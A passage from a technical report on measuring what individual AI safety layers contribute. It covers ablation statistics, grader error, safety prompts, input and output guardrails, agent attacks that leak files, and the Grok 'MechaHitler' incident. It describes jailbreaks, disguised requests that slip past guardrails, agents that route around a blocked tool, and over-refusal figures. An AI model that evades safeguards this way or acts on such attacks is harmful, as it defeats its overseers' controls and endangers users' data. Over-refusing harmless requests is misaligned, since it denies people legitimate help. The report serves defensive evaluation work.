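| Strongly trained model, prompt removed from the full system | 0.3% and 0.2% | 39,000 |
| A doubling from a low rate | 1.0% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| A doubling on harder requests | 10% and 5% | 430 |

Hard requests are worth the extra effort because they reduce the sample size needed. Each of the last two rows compares a rate with twice that rate, but the harder set needs less than a tenth as many requests. The table also helps in interpreting many published comparisons. A benchmark of 100 harmful requests can detect a layer that stops a third of the attacks that succeed against a weak model, but it has almost no chance of detecting a guardrail that prevents 600 harmful answers per 100,000.

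A system that shows no failures in a test may still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent requests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. So 100 requests without a failure rule out only rates above about 3%. For larger samples, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of requests, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

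Repeating a request adds less information than trying a new one. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their attack three times on each of 100 requests with no safeguard, the correlation between the outcomes of two runs averaged 0.62, largely because some requests are easier to get answered than others. With that correlation, the 300 attempts estimate the attack success rate about as precisely as one attempt on each of 134 different requests.

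### Comparing the same requests

The formula overstates the number needed when both configurations receive the same requests, as they should. The tester can then compare outcomes request by request. Suppose 200 disguised requests go to a system with and without its safety prompt, with these invented results:

| | Harmful answer without the prompt | No harmful answer without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
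| **Harmful answer with the prompt** | 18 | 2 |
| **No harmful answer with the prompt** | 12 | 168 |

Attack success is 10% with the prompt (20 of 200) and 15% without it (30 of 200). A test that treated these as two unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.13, which most researchers would not regard as evidence of a difference. McNemar's test uses only the 14 requests whose outcome changed between the two runs. Of these, 12 attacks succeeded only without the prompt and 2 succeeded only with it. If the prompt made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1.3%. The data therefore suggest that the prompt helped.

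Pairing can greatly reduce the sample size needed when failures are rare. If every request that defeats the full system would also defeat it with a layer missing, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1.0% takes about 1,600 paired requests instead of 4,700. However, at least six requests must change outcome for the exact test to give a p-value below 0.05, even if all the changes go the same way.

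### Grading the answers

The tester also has to decide what counts as a refusal or a harmful answer. Röttger and colleagues labelled every XSTest response by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusals include replies that object to a question and then answer it. Their annotators agreed on 94–98% of cases, depending on the model. Counting partial refusals as refusals can change the false refusal rate a good deal. Llama 2 without a system prompt fully refused 14% of the safe requests and partially refused another 15.6%, so its false refusal rate was 14% without partial refusals and about 30% with them.

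For harmful requests, the tester faces the opposite question of how much help makes an answer harmful. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 542 biology prompts, counts a substantive answer as a non-refusal even if it comes with warnings or is incomplete, and counts generic information as a refusal. It first checks whether the vendor's system reported a refusal or a filter block, and records either one as a refusal. That works for rating a whole system, but for an ablation the tester should record refusals and filter blocks separately, and also record which model answered. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI handled Claude Fable 5's switches to Opus by publishing one set of scores that included the Opus answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

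Few testers can read thousands of answers, so most use software to grade them. Cui and colleagues graded responses to their full set of 80,000 requests by searching for typical refusal phrases, and used GPT-4 to grade the smaller sets. In samples from two models, the methods differed by 2.4% and 1.2%. Differences of this size matter little when one model refuses 10% of requests and another 90%, but they could hide a one-point effect. A safety prompt may also change how a model words its refusals, and phrase matching would then miss more of them in one configuration than in the other.

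Language models used as graders sometimes judge the same text differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 6,474 pairs of calls in which the same grader, at its most deterministic setting, received identical text. The score differed in 17.6% of pairs and the harm label in 4.7%. At the harm-label rate, grading 200 identical answers twice would produce about nine apparent changes in outcome, more than half as many as in the safety-prompt example above. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore took the majority of five judgements for each distinct answer and used that verdict wherever the answer occurred.

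The same grader gave no verdict on 240 of 8,003 responses. These were concentrated among successful attacks: 197 came from the optimised attack, and 152 of those 197 proved to be harmful answers. Scoring every missing verdict as harmless would have lowered the unprotected model's attack success rate from 74% to 66%. The rate with the guardrail would have stayed at 3%, because the grader gave a verdict on every response in that configuration. This scoring would therefore have understated the guardrail's effect by 8 percentage points. A second grader from another developer resolved all 240 cases.

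One of the paper's two authors then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts or which safeguard was in use. The grader's five judgements had been split on 341 of these responses and unanimous on 80, and it had abstained on the other 197. The human agreed with the grader on 56% of the split cases and 79% of the unanimous ones, and with the second grader on 77% of the abstentions. The figure for unanimous cases is perhaps the most worrying, since a tester would normally accept those without checking them, though 80 responses are too few for a precise estimate. The human also labelled more of the responses harmful than the graders did, 494 against 402. Using the human labels where available raised measured attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. Errors of this size can't explain a fall from 74% to 3%, but they could easily reverse the order of two safeguards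 a few points apart.

When harmful answers are very rare, false alarms become the main problem. Suppose a grader catches every harmful answer but also marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful. For the invented strongly trained system, the measured rates would be about 1.2% with the guardrail and 1.8% without it, instead of 0.2% and 0.8%. The difference in percentage points barely changes, but the guardrail appears to stop a third of successful attacks instead of three quarters. A person can correct most of this error by reading every answer the grader marks as harmful, only a few dozen in a run of 2,000, and a random sample of the rest to find any harmful answers it missed.

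### Agents: agreeing to an act and carrying it out

An agent can run commands and change files, so its reply alone is not enough to score it. A model may agree to a harmful act that the surrounding software then blocks, or write a cautious final message after causing harm. OpenAI's agent tests for GPT-6 Astra assess the agent's actions as well as its final response.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) recorded all the traffic between three agent programs and five language models while another agent tried to trick them into running a program that would leak files. The model refused in 50.1% of the 900 runs, began the harmful task but stopped by itself in 13.8%, and complied but was blocked by the agent software in 9.1%. The attack succeeded in the remaining 27.0%. An AI judge classified each run twice, and a person settled the 94 cases where the two verdicts differed or the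 judge could not decide.

When the OpenClaw agent program ran the model Kimi K2.7 Code, the model went along with one of the attacks in 100% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 0%. A tester who scored only the model's willingness would have concluded that the system had no defences, while one who scored only the outcome might have credited the model's safety training. The same attack on the same model succeeded in 35% of runs with the Hermes agent program and 100% with Claude Code. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so OpenClaw's 0% is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

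An attack can continue after a command is blocked. Han found that after the agent software refused an action, the model often tried to get the same result another way, such as using the terminal when the file-writing tool was blocked. The score should therefore depend on the state of the machine at the end of the run, not on the first block.

A refusal by the model doesn't always reflect its training alone, either. Hermes adds a warning to messages from other agents, telling the model to treat them as untrusted. In one combination where the model had refused all 20 times, Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, and the attack then succeeded in 12 of 20 runs. Sorting outcomes by the layer that stopped the attack also credits only the first layer to act. The software can't block a command if the model has already refused, so it might stop more than the observed 9.1% of runs if the model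 refused less often.

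## Removing the safety prompt

Testers can measure the effect of a safety prompt by replacing it with neutral wording, as Han did with the warning in the Hermes agent program. Deleting the prompt removes both the instructions about refusing and a block of text at the top of the conversation, which might affect the model's answers regardless of its content. To separate these effects, testers can run the model with no system prompt, with a neutral prompt about as long as the safety prompt, and with the safety prompt itself. The difference in results between the neutral prompt and the safety prompt is the effect of the safety instructions, and the difference between no prompt and the neutral prompt is the effect of having any prompt at all.

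### Neutral prompts and wordings

A prompt that seems neutral, such as a line telling the model to be a helpful assistant, may reduce refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compared eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. The models were least inclined to refuse when the prompt encouraged direct, helpful answers. Instructions about date formats or units of measurement are less likely to have this effect.

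Both the neutral and the safety prompt should be tested in several wordings. Röttger and colleagues found cases in which a minimal change to the system prompt or the request changed a model's response from a refusal to an answer. Testing three wordings of each prompt, plus no system prompt, takes seven runs. The tester should report the rate for each wording as well as the average. If three wordings of the same policy gave attack success rates of 3%, 4% and 11%, a deployer would want to know that before anyone edited the prompt.

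Some models have no separate place for a system prompt. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) excluded one such model, Molmo2, from its prompt comparison because an instruction in the user's message would not have been directly comparable to a system prompt.

### Checking what was removed

A model may receive a system prompt even when the tester leaves it empty. With Grok 4 Fast, xAI places a fixed safety prefix before the customer's system message. A customer who compares a safety prompt with no system message is therefore comparing xAI's prefix plus that prompt with the prefix alone. Similarly, the template that formats conversations for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, inserts a default line about being a helpful assistant if the system message is missing.

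Defaults can also change. Meta released Llama 2 with a recommended safety prompt and dropped it after criticism, including in an early version of the study by Röttger and colleagues. Two testers who ran Llama 2 "with default settings" a few months apart could therefore have tested different configurations. A tester can print the exact text that reaches an open model after formatting, but often cannot do this for a closed model, so the accurate label for the first condition is then "no prompt of ours".

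The opposite mistake is to delete the whole system prompt, which may contain more than a refusal policy. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4's system prompt also contains a warning about jailbreaks and instructions meant to reduce deception and political bias. In July 2025, xAI added lines telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. It did so after the model, asked for its surname, searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) reproduces the lines in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*. Anyone who deleted the whole prompt would bring that fault back and might blame the missing refusal policy for it. It is better to replace only the sentences about refusing with neutral ones of similar length.

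### How a prompt changes behavior

A safety prompt is part of the text from which the model predicts each next token. Adding "refuse requests for weapons" makes the opening words of a refusal more likely because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions. A safety prompt should therefore have little effect on a model that never learned to follow them. The prompt does not change the model's weights, so its effect lasts only while it is in the text.

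Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of this in the InstructGPT paper. They had GPT-3 and InstructGPT complete 5,000 sentence openings with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic scorer, the Perspective API, then rated the toxicity of each completion. The table gives the average scores for the largest models, where higher means more toxic.

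| Model | No instruction | Respectful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Neither the respectful instruction nor the training lowered GPT-3's score by itself, but together they lowered it by 0.035. Removing the instruction from the combination raises the score by 0.038, and removing the training raises it by 0.037, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to more than twice the total improvement. Each component looks responsible for the whole improvement because the two work only in combination, which is the opposite of redundancy.

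The last column suggests that training had mainly made the model more obedient. The offensive instruction raised InstructGPT's score by 0.166, about three times as much as GPT-3's. This fits how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, because it told the people ranking answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. The comparison therefore shows how a prompt interacts with training to follow instructions, but is weaker evidence about training to refuse.

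In these scores, InstructGPT's average under the respectful instruction was 16% lower than GPT-3's, a smaller reduction than the paper's figure of 25% fewer toxic outputs. The two figures may differ because one counts toxic outputs and the other averages scores.

Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering can also use a prompt more visibly. xAI reports that one such model, Grok 4, explicitly reasoned about the refusal policy when the policy was in its prompt.

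### More refusals or better judgment

A model that refuses more harmful requests under a safety prompt may have become better at recognising them, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind. Röttger and colleagues provide figures for both possibilities. They ran Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B with and without their developers' safety prompts on the 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests in XSTest. The remaining responses in each row were partial refusals or, for safe requests, ordinary answers.

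| Model and prompt | Unsafe: fully refused | Unsafe: fully answered | Safe: fully refused | Safe: partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 23.5% | 64% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 87.5% | 3.5% | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 2, no prompt | 97.5% | 0% | 14% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2, safety prompt | 99.5% | 0% | 38% | 21.6% |

Mistral 7B, which had little safety training, fully answered 128 unsafe requests without the safety prompt and 7 with it. Llama 2 fully answered none even without its prompt, so the prompt had almost nothing left to prevent, and it more than doubled full refusals of safe requests. For example, Llama 2 could explain Hitler's reasons for invading Poland until the prompt was added, when it would no longer engage with historical questions that mentioned him.

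In Mistral AI's own test, the model declined all 175 harmful requests with the safety prompt on, according to *Mistral 7B* (2023). Röttger and colleagues used different requests, but their results in the Mistral rows make it very unlikely that the model would have declined all 175 without the prompt. *Mistral 7B* also reports how the prompt affected ordinary usefulness. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of 10, was 6.84 with no prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's safety prompt and 6.38 with Llama 2's longer one.

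Signal detection theory offers a way to separate judgment from general reluctance. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily. Applied to the full refusals in the table, the formulas give Mistral 7B a d′ of 1.7 without the prompt and 2.5 with it, while c falls from 1.6 to 0.1. The prompt made that model much readier to refuse and somewhat more discriminating. For Llama 2, d′ hardly moves (3.0 without the prompt, 2.9 with it), but c falls from −0.4 to −1.1. Its prompt bought extra refusals and no better judgment.

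Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the same two measures on a much larger scale. They tested eight kinds of prompt, each at three levels of detail and in three wordings, for 72 prompts in all. The kind of prompt had a clear effect on c and a much smaller, less consistent effect on d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusing first (average c of 0.30) than under prompts that put answering first (0.55). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also produced more refusals without a significant change in d′.

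The study has some gaps as a measure of what a safety prompt adds. Its statistical tests compare kinds of prompt with each other but not with the no-prompt condition. The more detailed prompts were also longer, and without a neutral prompt of equal length, the study can't show how much of their effect came from length. It counts only outright refusals, so a model that answers a harmful request with a safe alternative is scored as a miss. The automatic grader, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with a human on 69% of 105 responses. The three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 of the XSTest requests, so the main finding rests on the ten open models.

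*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) compared prompts that ranked helpfulness and safety differently, and found that those favouring safety increased false refusals. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* found that safety prompts brought limited and inconsistent gains in models that handle both images and text. In the worst case, they led Qwen3-VL to refuse 43.7% of the harmless questions in one set.

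### A prompted model against a safety-trained one

An experiment for CS 2881r, a Harvard course on AI safety, tested whether a prompt could substitute for safety training. It compared two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had no extensive safety training, while RealSafe-R1-8B had additional training to make it refuse harmful requests.

The experimenter wrote three safety prompts. The minimal one was a few sentences asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse unsafe requests briefly. Another listed eight general principles, such as putting harmlessness first and respecting privacy. The third was about thirty lines of specific rules. The experimenter tested each model with every combination of the three prompts, including none, which gave eight conditions per model.

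Every condition received 500 requests: 200 toxic requests from OR-Bench, 150 harmless ones from its main set, 50 from its hard subset, and 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The experimenter ran the whole test three times, drawing new requests each time.

Every prompt greatly increased DeepSeek's refusals of toxic requests. With suitable prompts, its refusal rate on these requests came within 5% of RealSafe's, and it made about half as many false refusals as RealSafe on the hard subset and between a tenth and a fifth as many on the main set. The minimal prompt caused noticeably more false refusals than the others, perhaps because it gave so little guidance on which requests to refuse. Neither principles nor rules worked consistently better.

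Half as many refusals is still a lot, because RealSafe refused 98–100% of the hard subset and the prompted DeepSeek model therefore refused roughly half of it. RealSafe is also unusually cautious for a safety-trained model, and a better-calibrated one would have been harder to beat. The toxic requests were plain, and a prompt may hold up much less well against an optimised attack.

The experimenter acknowledged two further problems. First, one model builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.1, so the gap between them does not measure safety training alone. Comparisons between prompts on the same model avoid this problem and are the sounder part of the experiment. Second, the results are imprecise. The false refusal rates varied widely, and with only three runs the experimenter did no significance tests. One request in the hard subset changes that subset's rate by two percentage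 points. On 200 toxic requests, a rate near 90% has a margin of error of about four points in a single run, nearly as large as the gap to RealSafe.

The MMLU-Pro scores don't show whether the prompts made the models less capable. A limit on answer length often cut DeepSeek off before it finished, which lowered its scores for reasons unrelated to safety. Both models were most accurate with the minimal prompt, but shorter reasoning might also explain that.

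A follow-up tested the prompts on three older commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusals of both toxic and harmless requests rose in every case. On the hard subset, the principles caused the fewest false refusals with GPT-4o and Claude, and the rules caused the fewest with Gemini. The minimal prompt's tendency to cause extra false refusals did not reappear with GPT-4o.

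### The Grok 4 card

Developers have the access to run this ablation properly on their own products, but they don't always publish the results. xAI writes that including the refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt "greatly reduces response rate on harmful queries" and made the model more precise, so that it refused only requests with clear intent to harm. The test set contained thousands of requests in several languages. With the safeguards in place, the API version of Grok 4 answered 0% of the plain harmful requests, 0% of those with a jailbreak in the user's message and 1% of those with a jailbreak in the system message.

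The card gives no results for the model without the policy, so its published table is consistent with an unprompted rate of either 10% or 70%. Those rates would imply very different things about the model's training. The card also describes input filters on the API and the web version but gives no results without them, so the filters may account for part of the near-zero rate. The card claims precision but reports no false refusal rate to support it. xAI's wording implies that the underlying model answered a substantial share of harmful requests, but the card gives no figure.

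The Grok 4 Fast card does compare the model's behavior with and without one instruction, though that instruction concerns honesty. xAI used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to say things it does not believe. Adding a few sentences that told the model to answer truthfully lowered its rate of dishonest answers by 26 percentage points when it reasoned before answering (from 47% to 21%) and by 9 points when it did not (from 63% to 54%). The Grok 4 card lacks a similar comparison for the refusal policy.

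### The July 2025 Grok incident

On July 8, 2025, the Grok chatbot that replies to users on the social network X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode resembles a natural experiment on prompts, because xAI says the instructions had changed while the model stayed the same. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

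Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that feeds the chatbot and accidentally added outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" to find the sentences responsible, and named three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the model to put engagement ahead of its core values and to amplify hate speech already in a thread.

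This is ablation at the level of single sentences, and it implicated different lines from the one many observers had plausibly blamed, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI added that line over the preceding weekend and removed it on the Tuesday of the incident. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, also suspected it at first, then noted that the three lines xAI identified had never appeared in the prompts the company published. Outsiders who relied on the published prompts therefore could not have tested the effect of removing those three lines.

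The episode is weaker evidence about prompts than a controlled ablation. Both sets of instructions were in force when the offensive posts appeared, and only xAI's unpublished experiments separate their effects. xAI gave no rates for any of its ablations. The requests were not fixed either, since users who saw the first posts could set out to provoke more. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. That would mean the weights changed as well as the prompt, though xAI's later account contradicts this.

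Another objection is that the prompt changed the behavior but wasn't the real problem. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the system prompt can't push other models into racism and Nazism. Willison added that even if the change did unlock the behavior, this suggested that xAI's safety work was looser than other developers'. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably played a part.

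Some direct evidence supports this objection. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* reports that a CNN correspondent asked Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT to take on "an edgy, white nationalist tone" and say whether people should be careful around Jews. Gemini and ChatGPT refused, and Grok complied. However, the correspondent asked for the offensive tone outright in an ordinary message, whereas xAI's three lines were in the system prompt and did not mention race or religion.

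xAI's explanation and Bicking's objection can both be true. Adding the lines may have caused the posts, in the sense that the same model would have behaved acceptably without them, and stronger safety training might have made the same lines harmless. That would be an interaction between prompt and training of the kind visible in the InstructGPT figures. To measure it, a tester would put the three lines into the system prompts of several differently trained models, send each model the same set of X threads with and without the lines, and compare how much the rate of hateful replies rises. Nobody outside xAI could have run the Grok part of that test at the time, because the lines were not public until after the company had removed them.

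## Removing the input guardrail

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published perhaps the fullest comparison of a live chat service with its guardrail on and off. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model R1, gives results for R1 and for V3, a non-reasoning model, with and without the "risk control system" the company runs on its own service.

### DeepSeek's risk control

After each exchange, the service checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends both the question and the answer to V3 with eleven written standards on matters such as illegal advice, invented private data and manipulation by jailbreaks. V3 lists any standards the answer breaks, and the service may then retract the answer. The user's question triggers the check, but V3 evaluates the answer, so the system is partly an output guardrail.

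To test it, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 types of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, rejected and unsafe. Safe answers were relevant, acknowledged the risk and gave suitable warnings. Rejected answers were those the model refused to give or the service retracted. The rest were unsafe. For a second test, DeepSeek combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The safe column in the table is 100% minus the published unsafe and rejected rates.

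| Model and setting | Plain: unsafe | Plain: rejected | Plain: safe | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: rejected | Jailbreak: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, risk control off | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1, risk control on | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| V3, risk control off | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| V3, risk control on | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |

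On the plain questions, risk control cut R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points and its safe answers by 5.0, so rejections rose by 21.7 points. That is about 187 fewer unsafe answers and 56 fewer safe ones. V3's safe answers also fell by 5.0 points, but its unsafe answers fell less than R1's, by 12.3 points.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad a rejection is. In another test, with 9,330 questions in 50 languages, DeepSeek gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and 0 for an unsafe answer. On that scale, risk control raised R1's score from 74.2% to 85.9% of the maximum. It would raise R1's score on the 1,120 plain questions from 73.7% to 86.0% on the same scale, so on average the system seems to work about as well across the 50 languages as in Chinese and English. But if a rejection earned no points, risk control would lower R1's score on the plain questions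 from 69.2% to 64.2%.

All 1,120 questions touch on some risk, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the system retracts answers to ordinary questions. The keyword step probably keeps that rate low, because V3 reviews only exchanges that contain a keyword match. The keywords may also explain why the effect varies by subject. For R1, risk control removed 77% of unsafe answers about illegal behavior but only 54% of those involving discrimination, which people can raise without using an obvious trigger word.

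Risk control removed a larger share of R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks (95%) than on plain questions (66%). This is surprising because jailbreaks are meant to make harmful requests harder to catch. The jailbreak templates may contain more trigger words, in which case V3 would have reviewed more exchanges. DeepSeek also changed the grader's instructions for the jailbreak test, so small differences between the two halves of the table mean little. The templates came from a fixed collection, so the results may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the system.

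Risk control also hides a large difference between the two models. R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks was 49.5 percentage points higher than V3's without risk control, but only 2.0 points higher with it. A developer who compared them on DeepSeek's own service would find them about equally resistant to jailbreaks. If the developer then downloaded R1 and ran it without a guardrail, it would give unsafe answers to 86% of the jailbreak questions, compared with 36% for V3.

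DeepSeek also concludes that reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, rely more heavily on risk control. The table supports this for R1, but DeepSeek could test o1 only as a complete service and couldn't tell how many of its rejections came from a filter. DeepSeek reports that risk control raised R1's average safety score on six public benchmarks from 85.9% to 95.0%. Only the score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, changed, rising from 35.0% to 89.3%. DeepSeek attributes R1's low starting score there largely to requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics.

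### Llama Guard 3 at the input and at the output

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports figures that separate the effect of checking requests from the effect of checking answers, which DeepSeek's comparison can't do. Meta tested the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, in three configurations. The table shows how each configuration changed the results on English prompts compared with the model alone.

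| Llama Guard 3 checks | Policy violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests only | −76% | +95% |
| Answers only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

Suppose the model alone would produce 100 violations. An input check on requests stops 76 of them, an output check on answers stops 75, and the two together stop 86. So 65 of the violations would be caught by both checks (76 + 75 − 86), 11 by only the input check, and 10 by only the output check. If the two checks failed independently, 6 violations would get past both, but 14 do.

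Checking requests and checking outputs prevent about the same number of violations, but checking requests causes many more false refusals. Removing the input check from the full system raises violations from 14 to 25 per 100 and lowers false refusals from about twice the model's own rate to 1.25 times that rate. Removing the output check raises violations to 24 per 100 and barely reduces false refusals. For this model and classifier, a developer who can run only one check would do better to check the output.

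These are relative changes, so a rise of 102% could mean going from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a test of cybersecurity risks in the same family of models, gives absolute false refusal rates for borderline requests. The rate was negligible without Llama Guard, 2% when Llama Guard checked only answers, and 10% when it also checked requests. With both checks, violations fell by 50.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

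An input guardrail probably refuses more harmless requests than an output guardrail because it must decide without seeing the answer, and many alarming questions have harmless answers. But only an input guardrail can save the computation of generating an answer, and some operators may not want the model to process certain requests at all.

The results also varied by language and subject. The input check stopped 76% of violations in English but 34% in Italian and 38% in French. For hate speech in English, the input check stopped 36% of violations, the output check 82% and both together 91%. For suicide and self-harm, the input check stopped 62%, the output check 31% and both together 62%. The hate speech percentages match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11, and several other categories fit similarly small counts, so the results by subject may rest on very few violations.

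### Counting who refused

DeepSeek's "rejected" column combines refusals by the model with retractions by the service. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that someone testing their own input guardrail can separate its blocks from the model's refusals using the replies already stored. When the guardrail blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never queries the model, so no request can count as both a block and a refusal by the model. The tester searches the stored replies for exact copies of the message, counts those as blocks, and runs a refusal grader on the rest. The match must be exact because a search for similar wording would also pick up the model's own refusals.

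If the guardrail blocks b requests and the model refuses r of the rest, the guardrail's share of all refusals is b / (b + r). This share can reveal a guardrail that does nothing. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, two guardrails in front of the same model looked almost equally good, with 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests refused. The first guardrail had blocked 99 requests itself, while the second had blocked none and the model had refused all 91.

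In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested one guardrail with two open models, using 100 disguised harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise. How much the guardrail contributed depended almost entirely on the text they gave it as input.

| What the guardrail received | Blocks | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful, because the request took a route the guardrail doesn't cover | 0 | All | 0% |
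| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The conditions in the first two rows can occur in a real deployment, but those in the last row can't, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. Testers can still create them by accident. Zhang and colleagues traced this mistake to reference code that stores only one prompt for each test case and so can't distinguish the benchmark's request from the version the attacker sends. They found a similar hazard in other released code, but no published result that it had distorted.

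The 0% row reflects a gap in the guardrail's coverage, not poor accuracy. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues also sent harmless requests by the uncovered route, and the guardrail blocked neither the harmful nor the harmless ones because it never received their content. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but a guardrail that covers the route can. In the same test, a guardrail that covered it blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests.

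### Share and effect

A guardrail may account for a large share of the refusals but prevent few harmful answers. Suppose it blocks 98 of 100 harmful requests, and the underlying model would have refused 95 of those 98 anyway. The guardrail's share of the refusals is at least 98%, yet removing it would lead to only three more harmful answers. The other two requests reach the model with or without the guardrail, so removing it doesn't change how the model responds to them.

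The guardrail's share is this high only because it acts first. If the developer ran the same check after the model had replied, the model would refuse the 95 requests and the check would block the remaining three. The check's share would fall to about 3%, and users would get the same number of harmful answers.

For a guardrail that either blocks a request or passes it on unchanged, the effect on attack success is

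effect = (1/n) × Σ h(x), summed over the blocked requests

where n is the number of harmful requests in the test, and h(x) is 1 if the underlying model would answer request x harmfully and 0 if it wouldn't. The share depends on how many requests the guardrail blocks, and the effect on which ones. The formula also shows how to save work. After a run with the guardrail on, the tester only has to send the blocked requests to the underlying model. The same sum over harmless requests, with h(x) equal to 1 when the model would have answered, gives the rise in false refusals.

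Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, provide enough detail to calculate both quantities. They stored one answer to each of 970 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Jev, a model that returns a probability in reply to a question written by the developer, then scored each prompt for harmfulness. The guardrail blocked every prompt with a score of 0.5 or more. The stored answers were the same with the guardrail on and off, so random variation in the model's replies couldn't affect the comparison. Of the 970 prompts, 720 were harmful, with these results:

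| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by the model | 527 | 17 |
| Refused by the model | 193 | 5 |
| Blocked by the guardrail | – | 698 |

With the guardrail on, it accounts for 698 of the 703 refusals, or 99.3%. Without it, the model refused 188 of those 698 prompts itself, so the guardrail prevented 510 answers, or 70.8 per 100 harmful prompts. This effect is large because the model alone answered 73% of the harmful prompts. The model name in the paper is that of the pretrained version, not the instruction-tuned one, which helps explain why it refused so few.

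Not every answer to a harmful prompt is harmful. One author read 40 of the 527 answers and judged 34 harmful, so the guardrail probably prevented around 430 harmful answers rather than 510.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment also shows that blocking a request does not always prevent harm. Without the guardrail, 39–60% of the disguised attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the disguise. When the guardrail received the disguised requests, it blocked 28–30% of them but lowered attack success by only 9–20 percentage points, and one of the four reductions was not statistically significant. When it received the plain requests instead, it lowered attack success by 38–59 points. An evaluation that gave the guardrail the plain requests would therefore overstate its effect on disguised attacks by a factor of three to six.

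### When the guardrail has several stages

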